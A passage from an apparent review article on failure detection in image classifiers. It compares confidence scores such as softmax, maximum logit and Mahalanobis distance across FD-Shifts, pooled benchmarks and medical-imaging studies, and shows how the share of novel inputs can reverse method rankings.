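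ConfidNet's results vary the most between datasets. It beats both softmax baselines on CAMELYON-17 tissue slides, including those from the new hospital, but on familiar iWildCam wildlife photographs its AURC is more than twice that of plain softmax. A paper that tested ConfidNet on only one of these datasets could accurately report a clear improvement or a clear failure, depending on which it used.

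The comparison somewhat favors softmax because it uses the better of two softmax baselines, which is only known after the test. Dropout softmax is usually the stronger one on CNNs, but it requires 50 runs of the network for every input. Against plain softmax alone, the three learned methods still win only nine of the 36 comparisons, up from four.

Choosing between the two baselines can matter more than choosing a new method. With the ViT on familiar CAMELYON-17 slides, AURC × 1000 is 0.05 for dropout softmax and 0.09 for plain softmax. On slides from the new hospital, the values are 304 and 62.5. Someone who chose the better baseline on familiar slides would therefore have almost five times the AURC of the alternative at the new hospital. For a hospital that expects its slides to change, advice to use softmax is incomplete without specifying which of the two baselines to use.

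Deep Gamblers did better when Jaeger and colleagues ignored its abstention output. The dropout-averaged softmax of the same type of network came first or tied for first on three of the six familiar test sets. The Deep Gamblers loss function seems to have helped the classifier or its softmax output more than it produced a useful new score. The benefit did not carry over to every shift, since the AURC × 1000 was 273 at the new hospital.

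### Scores designed for novel inputs

The maximum logit and Mahalanobis distance are meant to detect novel inputs, and they often do so better than softmax. On CNNs, the maximum logit has a lower (better) AURC than plain softmax in eight of the eleven tests with novel inputs. In the twelve tests without them, it is worse in ten and tied in two.

The improvement is largest on CIFAR-100. With TinyImageNet as the novel collection, the maximum logit reduces AURC × 1000 from 321 to 270. On familiar images, however, it raises AURC × 1000 from 70.2 to 87.6.

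| Test (ViT) | Softmax | Dropout softmax | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, familiar | 86.1 | 113 | 111 | 188 |
| iWildCam, held-out classes | 267 | 163 | 271 | 360 |
| CAMELYON-17, new hospital | 62.5 | 304 | 61.0 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-100, familiar | 14.2 | 13.7 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, held-out subtypes | 70.0 | 76.3 | 86.1 | 158 |
| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 | 238 | 240 | 226 | 219 |
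| CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet | 255 | 232 | 253 | 222 |
| SVHN, held-out digits | 147 | 136 | 146 | 124 |

Mahalanobis distance shows the same pattern on the ViT. It beats plain softmax in eight of the eleven tests with novel inputs but loses in all twelve other tests. On the held-out SVHN digits, its AURC × 1000 is 124, compared with 147 for softmax. On familiar iWildCam photographs, it is 188, compared with 86.1 for softmax.

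The size of the iWildCam gap is uncertain. In a separate table on rounding errors, Jaeger and colleagues report an AURC × 1000 of 177.0 for softmax with a ViT on familiar iWildCam images, which would make the difference small. The two tables also have different values for the ViT on CAMELYON-17 and SVHN, perhaps because the networks were trained differently. Their values match on CIFAR-100, where softmax clearly outperforms Mahalanobis distance on familiar images, at 14.2 against 21.4.

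Detecting unusual inputs and detecting failures conflict most clearly on the held-out subtypes of CIFAR-100. A type of tree missing from training may look unusual to the network and still get the correct label. On this test, Mahalanobis distance has more than twice the AURC of softmax.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that methods from out-of-distribution detection are useful only for a narrow range of shifts. They say that the advantage already disappears for near novelty, with Mahalanobis distance on SVHN as the only exception. In their table, however, Mahalanobis distance on the ViT comes first in three of the four near-novelty tests, though its lead over the next-best score is small on the two CIFAR tests (219 against 226, and 185 against 190). It comes last on the fourth test, which uses the held-out iWildCam classes.

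These scores don't always beat softmax on far-novel inputs either. With SVHN as the novel collection, Mahalanobis distance does worse than softmax for the ViTs trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The results support preferring these scores when novel inputs are the main concern and the designer can test the scores on similar data, but not using them as a general replacement for softmax.

### Better classifiers and kinds of uncertainty

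Changing the classifier often had a larger effect than changing the confidence score. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, AURC ranges from 5.22 to 6.38 across the confidence scores on the CNN, while plain softmax on the ViT reaches 0.95. Accuracy rises from 94.35% to 98.76% with the ViT, but failure AUROC rises only from 0.937 to 0.949. Jaeger and colleagues find that on most datasets, as here, the ViT has lower AURC mainly because it makes fewer errors. iWildCam is the exception, and they suggest that features learned from ImageNet may not transfer well to its photographs.

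The experiments also tested a common theory that expected entropy measures ambiguity in the data, such as an image that could show either of two animals, while mutual information measures uncertainty due to limited training data. If the theory is right, expected entropy should work better on familiar inputs and mutual information on novel ones.

Expected entropy usually worked better on familiar inputs. But on CNNs, mutual information beat it in only two of the eleven tests on novel inputs, tied in one and lost in eight. On the held-out iWildCam classes, the AURC × 1000 was 218 for mutual information and 175 for expected entropy. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the expected benefits of these measures do not clearly distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

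### A rounding error that hides the baseline's quality

Jaeger and colleagues discovered a numerical fault in the softmax baseline while trying to save disk space. Their experiments produced terabytes of raw outputs, so they considered storing them as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. With 16-bit numbers, the baseline became much worse at ranking predictions. When they went back to 32 bits, they found that the fault still affected the ViT.

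Computers store probabilities with limited precision, so a value close enough to 1 is rounded to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens at 32 bits when the larger raw output exceeds the smaller by about 17. A prediction with a gap of 20 between the outputs is more confident than one with a gap of 18, but both score exactly 1, so no threshold can separate them. The gap at which rounding occurs is about 8 at 16 bits and about 37 at 64 bits.

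The table shows the results for plain softmax on familiar images. Accuracy is the same at all precisions because rounding changes the confidence score but not the predicted class.

| Network and dataset | Scores rounded to 1, at 32 bits | Failure AUROC × 100, 32 bits | Failure AUROC × 100, 64 bits | AURC × 1000, 32 bits | AURC × 1000, 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 85.85 | 94.90 | 3.48 | 0.95 |
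| ViT, BREEDS | 52.6% | 88.88 | 94.35 | 4.56 | 1.89 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 90.10 | 90.29 | 14.95 | 14.23 |
| CNN, SVHN | 17.3% | 92.81 | 92.87 | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| CNN, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.73 | 93.73 | 5.62 | 5.62 |

On CIFAR-10, about four in five images share the ViT's top score at 32 bits. Some of the classifier's few errors are among them, so the score can't separate these errors from the tied correct predictions, most of which had a larger lead. Ties lower the failure AUROC less when they include few failures. On CIFAR-100, almost a third of the ViT's scores round to 1, but the failure AUROC falls by only 0.19 points.

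The fault is large enough to reverse a comparison. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the ViT's maximum logit has an AURC × 1000 of 1.27, and Mahalanobis distance has 1.48. Softmax has 3.48 at 32 bits, worse than both, and 0.95 at 64 bits, better than both. The maximum logit skips the softmax step, so it doesn't produce these ties. A researcher using the usual 32-bit setting could therefore report that a new score beats softmax when the difference comes only from lost precision in the baseline.

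Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the raw outputs to 64 bits before applying softmax, as they did for the main benchmark. Converting afterward can't restore differences lost to rounding. Their alternative is temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by a constant before softmax. A constant above 1 reduces the leads, so fewer predictions reach a confidence of exactly 1. The problem is likely to matter more as classifiers improve, because very accurate networks tend to have very large leads.

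### How far the results reach

Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge that their CNN results don't represent the best CNNs of the time. They compare methods published up to 2022, all on image classification, so the benchmark can't show how later scores perform. No tested method beat softmax across the range, but that doesn't mean none could.

Small differences between methods are also weak evidence because they rest on few training runs. Most results are averages over five runs, but the CNN results on BREEDS come from only two. Jaeger and colleagues used ten CNN runs on CAMELYON-17 because its results varied so much. A difference such as 5.22 against 5.23 on CIFAR-10 is too small to justify choosing one method over another. The doubling of AURC for Mahalanobis distance on the held-out CIFAR-100 subtypes is much harder to attribute to chance.

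Pretraining also complicates the ViT results. The subtypes that BREEDS leaves out and the TinyImageNet photographs both come from ImageNet, so the ViT's pretraining data may have included similar or even identical images. Although these images are outside the data used to train the final classifier, success in separating them is weak evidence that the ViT could separate objects absent from all of its training data, such as a rare finding on a medical scan.

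The remaining limitation of FD-Shifts is its choice of AURC. When Traub and colleagues rescored the benchmark with AUGRC in 2024, the order of the leading methods changed on several familiar test sets, though many of the differences were small. The change weakens the case for softmax on CIFAR-10. Applying the AUGRC formula to the published accuracies and failure AUROCs gives about 4.9 for plain softmax and 4.6 for dropout softmax, both multiplied by 1,000. Deep Gamblers has 4.40, which beats both, although it was behind dropout softmax by AURC.

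Under AUGRC, dropout softmax still beats ConfidNet on familiar CIFAR-100 images. For CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 as the novel collection, softmax's AUGRC is at most about 3% worse than the best method's. Softmax therefore remains a competitive baseline after the rescoring, but these results don't show that it is the best score on every dataset.

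## Other benchmarks that pool errors and novel inputs

Jaeger and colleagues argued for a single failure label, but none of their tests mixes misclassified familiar inputs with novel ones. Other researchers have run mixed tests on photographs and on video.

### Errors, near novelty and far novelty in one ranking

*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, Koo and Hwang, 2021) calls the task "unknown detection". It uses "unknown" to mean a failure, which is either a misclassified familiar input or any novel input.

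Kim and colleagues built their smaller test set from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, such as flowers or trees. They trained classifiers on two classes from each group and used the other three as near-novel inputs. The far-novel inputs are house numbers, scenes, textures and random noise. The larger test set has 200 familiar ImageNet classes, 200 near-novel classes from related categories, and pictures of food, objects and places from other collections.

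While preparing their data, Kim and colleagues examined a fault in a widely used shrunken version of LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. Bad resizing left noise in the images, which a detector can pick up without recognizing anything about the scene. Earlier work had reported an outlier AUROC of 98.2% for Mahalanobis distance with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and LSUN as the novel data. With properly resized images and 40 familiar classes, the AUROC was 51.8%, close to chance. The familiar classes differ between the two tests, so the resizing may not explain the whole drop.

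The main measure is AURC on the whole mixture. Kim and colleagues avoided AUROC for the pooled task because each classifier makes its own errors. They compared the softmax baseline with ten other methods, five of which appear below. All values are AURC × 1000.

| Method | What it does | CIFAR, familiar only | CIFAR, pooled | ImageNet, familiar only | ImageNet, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Takes the highest class probability | 75.3 | 773 | 42.1 | 586 |
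| Deep Ensemble | Averages the probabilities of five networks | 47.3 | 732 | 29.6 | 570 |
| Outlier exposure | Trains the network to be unsure about unrelated images | 93.6 | 740 | 34.4 | 576 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Averages 50 runs with random units switched off | 66.2 | 792 | 39.1 | 585 |
| ODIN | Rescales the raw outputs and may slightly alter each image | 89.1 | 802 | 45.3 | 590 |
| Energy | Combines all the raw outputs, after extra training on unrelated images | 162 | 762 | 74.1 | 625 |

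Deep Ensemble came first on both test sets. It also had the highest accuracy (79.5% on the CIFAR classes, against 74.4% for a single network). Its confidence score is still the highest class probability, but averaged over five networks.

The ensemble's lead of 41 on CIFAR is more substantial than it looks next to 773, because the possible range is narrow. Going by the published test-set sizes, fewer than one in ten inputs is correctly classified. A single network could score about 697 with a perfect ranking and about 911 with a random one.

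Several methods rank differently in the two CIFAR columns. Dropout ranked familiar inputs better than softmax did but was worse on the pooled test, and outlier exposure did the opposite. Much of this difference comes from the mix of failures in the pooled test. Only about 3% are misclassified familiar inputs, and more than three quarters are far-novel images, on which outlier exposure does very well. With house numbers as the novel inputs, it raised the outlier AUROC from 75% to 96%. The pooled CIFAR score therefore mostly measures novelty detection, even though its label covers both kinds of failure.

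No method improved the detection of near-novel inputs by much. On the CIFAR classes, the outlier AUROC for these inputs was 72.2% with softmax and 75.5% with the ensemble, which scored highest.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that near-novel inputs are harder to reject than errors. On ImageNet, the softmax AURC × 1000 was 283 when the failures were near-novel images and 42 when they were misclassified familiar ones. These values aren't directly comparable, because there were 10,000 near-novel images but only roughly 1,900 errors, and more failures mean a higher AURC even for a perfect ranking. Normalizing the values as Cattelan and Silva do, with 0 for a perfect ranking and 1 for a random one, gives about 0.25 for near-novel images and 0.14 for errors. The near-novel value is still higher, but the ratio between the two falls from nearly seven to less than two.

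### Errors and novel inputs get similar scores

Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, study the same task under the name "unified open-set recognition". Open-set recognition is an older name for classifying known classes while rejecting new ones, and the unified version also rejects misclassified inputs. Their main image test uses CIFAR-100 as familiar data and TinyImageNet as novel data. They also test video classifiers of human actions, using clips from other video collections as novel inputs. They report pooled failure AUROC and AURC.

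For several methods, they also give the three pair probabilities that determine the AUROC scores. C stands for correct predictions, M for misclassified familiar inputs, and O for novel inputs.

| Score, on images | P(C above M) | P(C above O) | P(M above O) | Outlier AUROC | Pooled failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.857 | 0.847 | 0.506 | 0.756 | 0.849 |
| OLTR | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.522 | 0.771 | 0.859 |
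| PROSER | 0.778 | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.792 | 0.848 |
| ODIN | 0.808 | 0.884 | 0.644 | 0.817 | 0.867 |

With softmax, a randomly drawn misclassified image gets higher confidence than a randomly drawn novel image almost exactly half the time. Across all the methods in this analysis, this probability, P(M above O), ranged from 0.51 to 0.64 on images and from 0.49 to 0.64 on video. The scores of correct predictions were distinct from those of both groups.

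Rejecting both misclassified and novel inputs requires only one threshold, and softmax scores suit this task. Accepting all familiar inputs and rejecting only novel ones is much harder, because misclassified familiar inputs get scores similar to those of novel inputs. Cen and colleagues point out that false alarms in open-set recognition tend to be misclassified familiar inputs, which earlier papers on the subject had not considered.

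It also explains why nearly every method scored higher on the pooled task than on the ordinary one. The softmax baseline rises from 0.756 to 0.849 only because the misclassified inputs are labeled differently. The network and its confidence values are the same, so the higher score doesn't indicate a better detector.

The ranking of two methods can reverse when the task changes. PROSER, which reserves room for unknown classes during training, beats softmax by 3.6 points on outlier AUROC but scores very slightly lower on pooled failure AUROC. Its pooled AURC × 1000 is clearly worse (394 against 364, where lower is better) because its classifier is also less accurate (68.1% against 73.3%).

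Cen and colleagues found that the network's features for misclassified images were more similar to those for correctly classified images than to those for novel images. They attribute the overlap in scores between misclassified and novel images to the way the scores reduce features to a single number. A failure detector should reject both groups, so it doesn't need the information that distinguishes them.

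Several methods beat softmax on the pooled image test. The table gives AURC × 1000 for a network trained from scratch and for one pretrained on a much larger image collection.

| Method | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 364 | 260 |
| ConfidNet | 369 | 262 |
| Maximum logit | 351 | 250 |
| ViM | 342 | 247 |
| Outlier exposure | 340 | 256 |
| Ensemble | 315 | 240 |

ViM combines the raw outputs with a measure of how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of familiar inputs' feature vectors. ConfidNet shows the same pattern as in FD-Shifts. When trained from scratch, it has a slightly higher pooled AUROC than softmax (0.852 against 0.849), but lower accuracy and a worse AURC.

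Changing the temperature closes most of the gap to ViM. Dividing the pretrained network's raw outputs by 5 before softmax lowered its AURC × 1000 from 260 to 249, matching the maximum logit. P(C above O) rose from 0.906 to 0.939, while P(C above M) fell from 0.896 to 0.860. This was a net gain because the test had 10,000 novel images and far fewer errors. The test set's size is inferred from the published scores. A user would have to choose the temperature on other data and might choose a worse one.

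On video, softmax was harder to beat. Among classifiers trained from scratch without extra outlier clips, only one version of SIRC, which combines softmax with a second score, did better, with 172 against 173 for softmax.

Pretraining helped the classifier separate correct predictions from both misclassified and novel inputs. Outlier exposure helped with novel inputs but usually either failed to improve the ranking of errors or made it worse. Zhu (2023) also reports in *OpenMix* that outlier exposure does not help detect misclassified inputs. Kim and colleagues saw the same harm on CIFAR, but on ImageNet outlier exposure raised accuracy and improved the ranking of errors. They suspect that the choice of outlier images matters a lot.

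The two tasks conflict most clearly in an experiment that gives the detector five examples of each novel class in advance. SSD, a distance-based method, had the highest outlier AUROC, at 0.979, but its P(C above M) was only 0.701. Cen and colleagues built a method that relies on softmax for most inputs and adds distance information only when an input looks very unusual. Its outlier AUROC was lower, at 0.942, but it beat SSD on the pooled task, with an AURC × 1000 of 232 against 246 (lower is better). Few real systems will have labeled examples of novel classes in advance, so the result is better evidence about the scoring than about performance in practice.

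### Rejecting what the deployed classifier gets wrong

Neither benchmark includes covariate shift. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) adds it and uses the same rule as FD-Shifts, which is to accept an input if the deployed classifier classifies it correctly and reject it otherwise.

Earlier work on covariate shift aimed either to reject all shifted images or to accept them all. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renderings of known classes. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet classifies 36.2% of these images correctly, and a ResNet50 from CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, classifies 60.6% correctly. With either network, rejecting all the images would discard many correct predictions, while accepting them all would let through many errors.

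Averly and Chao also set a softmax threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. At that threshold, the ordinary network accepted 71.6% of the renderings and the CLIP network accepted 92.3%. If the goal were to reject every shifted image, the CLIP network would score much worse, even though it classifies the renderings far better.

Their study covers eight datasets of novel images, four datasets of shifted images, and networks including a vision transformer and several versions of CLIP. They compared five scores that work on any trained classifier: softmax, the maximum logit, energy, ViM, and GradNorm, which uses gradients.

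This benchmark sets the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of the correctly classified familiar images, then reports results separately for each group at that threshold instead of computing a single pooled number. For errors and novel inputs, it reports the share the system wrongly accepts. For shifted images, it reports an F1 score, which rewards accepting correct predictions and rejecting incorrect ones.

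- On misclassified familiar images, softmax had the lowest rate of wrong acceptance for every network in the main comparison.
- On shifted images, softmax was generally the best as well.
- On novel images no score won throughout. Softmax fell behind on the more accurate networks but came first with the CLIP ResNet50.

Using one threshold for all groups also shows how a score ranks shifted images against familiar ones, which the FD-Shifts tests apparently could not show. Averly and Chao found that the hard part is telling correctly classified shifted images from misclassified familiar ones, and that softmax did this much better than the alternatives.

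The usual threshold in novelty detection is set to accept 95% of familiar images, including those the classifier gets wrong. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, so including them lowers the threshold. Averly and Chao's threshold only has to accept correctly classified images, so it can be stricter, and every method rejected more novel images with it. Softmax improved the most and reached about the same level as the newer scores. Part of its reputation for weakness on novel inputs therefore comes from counting misclassified images among those it should accept.

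### The 2025 comparison of 22 scores

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ran the largest recent study of this kind, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested 22 confidence scores by AURC and AUGRC on two main kinds of network: VGG-13, a small convolutional network trained from scratch, and a pretrained vision transformer fine-tuned on each dataset. The familiar data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its 20 broad groups as classes, and TinyImageNet. They used three training methods and five random seeds.

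The novel inputs came from six collections. In previous benchmarks, researchers had mostly decided by hand which of these count as near or far. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured the distance between collections with CLIP and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into near, mid and far. The house-number collection was mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for TinyImageNet.

The study follows FD-Shifts in testing the two kinds of failure separately. One test compares novel inputs only with correctly classified familiar inputs, and the other covers misclassified familiar inputs.

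For each condition, the authors ranked the scores and looked for those that were statistically indistinguishable from the best one. The table shows which scores ranked highest.

| Failures in the test | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified familiar inputs | Softmax, GEN, learned confidence scores | Softmax, GEN |
| Near-novel | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | Mixed, including ViM, maximum logit and PCA reconstruction error |
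| Mid-novel | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-novel | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

GEN is another score computed from the class probabilities. CTM compares an input's features with what is typical for a class, fDBD measures how far they lie from the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide uses the nearest training examples. The reconstruction and residual scores measure how poorly a compressed description of the familiar features fits the new input.

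The best score therefore depends on the kind of failure and on the network. A designer with a vision transformer would choose softmax to detect errors and perhaps a reconstruction score to detect mid-novel inputs, but the study does not directly show which to use in a system that encounters both. A good reconstruction score might lose more on errors than it gains on novel inputs, as Mahalanobis distance often did in FD-Shifts.

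The leading groups are also less exact than they appear in the table. The tests compared pairs of scores at the 5% level without correcting for the number of pairs. With a stricter correction, every group kept its members but could gain others, so a score's absence from the table is weak evidence against it. The collections of novel inputs include a resized version of LSUN, apparently the kind in which Kim and colleagues had found noise from resizing.

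Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier then tried to predict which scores would work well from the network alone, without any novel data. They measured how tightly each class's features cluster and how well those features line up with the classifier's weights, fitted a model on VGG-13 networks, and applied it to ResNet-18 networks. The model selected about eight of the 22 scores for each network. The best selected score had an average AUGRC shortfall, relative to the best of all 22, that was 55% to 80% smaller than that of CTM, the strongest fixed choice.

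That figure overstates the method's benefit because it scores the list by its best member, and a user would not know which of the eight that is. On near-novel inputs, the average shortfall was 2.08 for always using CTM, 1.46 for random lists of eight, and 0.93 for the predicted list, so more than half of the improvement came from having eight candidates. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned vision transformers, random lists did about as well as the predicted ones.

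### Medical images

Medical benchmarks have mostly tested errors within the known classes. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six datasets from different kinds of scanner and camera, with no novel inputs in the test sets. None of the advanced scores consistently beat softmax, and methods that improved novelty detection or calibration did not necessarily find more errors.

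*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) adds covariate shift. Its four tasks use chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of cells, and CT images of lung nodules. The shifts include artificial corruption, images from other hospitals or laboratory batches, and disease subtypes missing from training. Every image still has a known label, so the benchmark has no novel inputs.

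The table gives AURC as a percentage for some of the tests.

| Test | Softmax | Dropout softmax | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers | DeVries and Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, familiar | 15.3 | 14.9 | 15.1 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-ray, other sources | 23.1 | 22.1 | 22.8 | 32.8 | 23.5 |
| Skin lesions, familiar | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.581 | 0.814 | 0.801 |
| Skin lesions, missing subtypes | 49.3 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 46.8 | 45.5 |
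| Lung nodules, familiar | 6.69 | 5.80 | 5.77 | 4.94 | 4.99 |
| Lung nodules, missing subtypes | 12.1 | 11.5 | 15.7 | 15.0 | 20.2 |

Bungert and colleagues conclude that no published method beat softmax across the range of failures, and that dropout softmax was best overall. They overstate the results by adding that the methods fail even in the settings they were made for. On the four familiar test sets, the three learned scores in the table beat plain softmax in 7 of 12 comparisons. Under shift, they beat it in only 7 of 27, so the main argument for softmax is its reliability when the images change.

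The skin-lesion values are the same to three digits with and without dropout on every test. Dropout seems to have had no effect there, so these results are not evidence that it helps.

Some results reverse sharply between test conditions, which the averages don't show. DeVries and Taylor's method performed best on skin images from one hospital but badly on those from another. On chest X-rays, dropout made every score worse on darker images and better on brighter ones. Testing a score at one new hospital is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform at the next. Bungert and colleagues consider the rate of silent failures too high for clinical use in three of the four tasks, whichever score the system uses.

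By contrast, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that feature-based scores perform best on OpenMIBOOD, a medical benchmark for out-of-distribution detection. A classifier used in a hospital will both misread scans and encounter diseases absent from its training data, but the medical studies described here evaluate these two problems separately.

The table compares the labels that each benchmark gives to the same four cases.

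| Benchmark | Familiar, correct | Familiar, wrong | Shifted, correct | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary outlier detection | Accept | Accept | Disputed | Reject |
| Kim and colleagues | Accept | Reject | Not tested | Reject |
| Cen and colleagues | Accept | Reject | Not tested | Reject |
| Averly and Chao | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, novelty tests | Accept | Removed | Not tested | Reject |
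| Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, error tests | Accept | Reject | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bernhardt and colleagues | Accept | Reject | Not tested | Not tested |
| Bungert and colleagues | Accept | Reject | Accept | Not tested |

### Failures in image segmentation

A segmentation model marks which parts of an image belong to an organ or a tumor, so its output can be partly right. Researchers usually measure its overlap with an expert's outline by the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. *Liver cancer segmentator* replaces the error rate in AURC with 1 minus the Dice score. A bad outline then raises AURC more than a slightly inaccurate one, and nobody has to choose a Dice score below which an outline counts as a failure. Adjusting the model's confidence for CT slice thickness and tumor size lowered this AURC from 16.6 to 10.5.

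*A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tests a deployed model on scans from 73 sites in eight countries. It criticizes earlier medical work for defining outliers by attributes chosen in advance, such as a type of disease, and seldom checking whether the model failed on them. One of the scans the model failed on shows very extensive metastases. Labeling scans by whether the model failed makes it unnecessary to decide whether this one is novel or merely difficult.

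Methods that required their own training did best in this study. The study also describes a practical drawback of the failure label. To set a threshold, a hospital needs examples of both failures and successes from its own scans, and failures are rare and slow to find when the model is good. After the model is updated, the hospital may have to find new examples.

### Softmax on newer networks

The FD-Shifts result in favor of softmax came largely from small convolutional networks, and later tests have confirmed only part of it for newer networks. Softmax has continued to do well at finding errors among the known classes. It performed best on fine-tuned vision transformers in the 2025 comparison, and Averly and Chao saw the same trends with CLIP's transformers as with their other networks. In *Evidential Uncertainty in Blood-Smear Image Classification*, softmax had the lowest AURC on clean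 images.

The evidence for softmax is weaker on novel inputs. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) tested many ImageNet networks on novel and shifted images, and found no method that consistently beat softmax by a significant margin. But in the 2025 comparison, other scores beat softmax on both kinds of network when the failures were novel inputs. Several scores also beat softmax in the pooled image test by Cen and colleagues, where novel inputs outnumbered errors by more than three to one.

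A more accurate classifier does not always have a more reliable softmax score. Averly and Chao tested a ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe that used stronger data augmentation, softened labels and longer training. It was more accurate than many of the other networks but accepted more errors and more novel inputs at the same threshold. Cattelan and Silva had found similar faults in accurate ImageNet classifiers and corrected many of them by rescaling the raw outputs. Anyone who uses softmax as the baseline for a new network should try this rescaling before concluding that a more elaborate score is better.

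## How the share and cost of novel inputs change the ranking

In the pooled tests by Kim and colleagues and by Cen and colleagues, novel inputs far outnumber misclassified familiar ones. This ratio depends largely on how many images the novel collections contain. The top-ranked method can change if the ratio changes or if a different kind of failure is judged more harmful.

### How much the errors count

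The pooled failure AUROC is a weighted average of P(C above M) and P(C above O), where w, the weight on the first, is the share of errors among all failures. ("Errors" here means misclassified familiar inputs.) Let π be the share of novel inputs in the test set and acc the accuracy on familiar inputs. Errors then make up (1 − π)(1 − acc) of the test set and novel inputs make up π, so:

w = (1 − π)(1 − acc) ÷ [(1 − π)(1 − acc) + π]

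If half the inputs are novel, misclassifications make up 16.7% of failures when the classifier is 80% accurate on the other half, and only 4.8% when it is 95% accurate. Like the CIFAR score of Kim and colleagues, a pooled score from such a test mostly measures novelty detection, and more so as classifiers make fewer errors.

Suppose two methods use the same classifier. Method 1 has a P(C above M) of 0.90 and a P(C above O) of 0.85, while method 2 has a P(C above M) of 0.85 and a P(C above O) of 0.90. The table shows their pooled failure AUROC for several shares of novel inputs.

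| Novel share | w at 80% accuracy | Method 1 | Method 2 | w at 95% accuracy | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.2% | 0.898 | 0.852 | 83.2% | 0.892 | 0.858 |
| 5% | 79.2% | 0.890 | 0.860 | 48.7% | 0.874 | 0.876 |
| 10% | 64.3% | 0.882 | 0.868 | 31.0% | 0.866 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 44.4% | 0.872 | 0.878 | 16.7% | 0.858 | 0.892 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 0.858 | 0.892 | 4.8% | 0.852 | 0.898 |

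The methods tie when w is ½, which happens at a novel share of 16.7% with 80% accuracy and 4.8% with 95% accuracy. Method 1 does better below that share, and method 2 does better above it. With 10% novel inputs, method 1 is therefore better at 80% accuracy and method 2 is better at 95%, although each method ranks every pair of groups the same way in both cases.

For a given classifier, AUGRC ranks confidence scores in the same order as the pooled failure AUROC, so it ranks the two methods the same way. At 80% accuracy, AUGRC × 1000 is 49 for method 1 and 54 for method 2 when 5% of inputs are novel, but 214 and 206 when 50% are.

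We can find the tie for any two scores on the same classifier. If one leads by d_M on P(C above M) and the other leads by d_O on P(C above O), they tie when:

π ÷ (1 − π) = (1 − acc) · d_M ÷ d_O

If one score leads on both, it wins with any mix.

### Reversals in published results

The FD-Shifts tests with novel inputs leave out the errors, so w is zero in all of them and this kind of reversal can't occur within a test. But the failure AUROCs that Jaeger and colleagues publish are enough to work out what would happen if the errors were included.

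Their vision transformer for CIFAR-100 has an accuracy of 91.6%. In detecting its errors on familiar images, softmax has an AUROC of 0.903 and the maximum logit 0.845. In detecting novel images from CIFAR-10, softmax has an AUROC of 0.919 and the maximum logit 0.943. When both kinds of failure are scored together, the two scores tie when about 17% of inputs are novel, and the maximum logit ranks higher above that share.

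If one test pooled all 9,000 familiar and 10,000 novel images, misclassified familiar images would make up only 7% of the failures, and the maximum logit would have a higher AUROC than softmax (0.936 against 0.918). If only 5% of the inputs were novel, softmax would have the higher AUROC (0.909 against 0.883). The larger test would therefore mislead someone choosing a score for a system that rarely encounters new classes.

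In a second case, Xia and Bouganis (*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2022) trained classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them with nine collections of novel inputs, ranging from closely related ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. They report separate AUROCs for errors and for each collection, each measured against correct predictions.

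On a ResNet-50 that misclassifies 19% of familiar images, softmax has an AUROC of 0.904 for detecting errors and an average of 0.910 for detecting novel inputs. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the raw outputs, has an AUROC of 0.821 for errors and an average of 0.921 for novel inputs. Because it is slightly better on novel inputs but much worse on errors, it overtakes softmax only once about 60% of the inputs are novel.

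At the threshold that accepts 95% of correct predictions, softmax and energy tie when about 30% of inputs are novel, a lower share than for the AUROC tie. Energy does better above that share. At this threshold, softmax accepts 52% of the errors and 43% of the novel inputs, while energy accepts 70% and 35%. These rates give the selective risk for any share of novel inputs. With 5% novel inputs, the risk is 13.7% for softmax and 16.4% for energy, and with 50% it is 40.9% and 38.7%. The two ties can differ because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a designer will use only one.

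A method can largely escape this trade-off if it improves the detection of novel inputs without spoiling the ranking of errors. Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC, one of the scores in the comparison by Cen and colleagues, to do this. It combines the softmax confidence s with a second score S₂ that responds to unusual features:

SIRC = −(1 − s) · (1 + exp(−b · (S₂ − a)))

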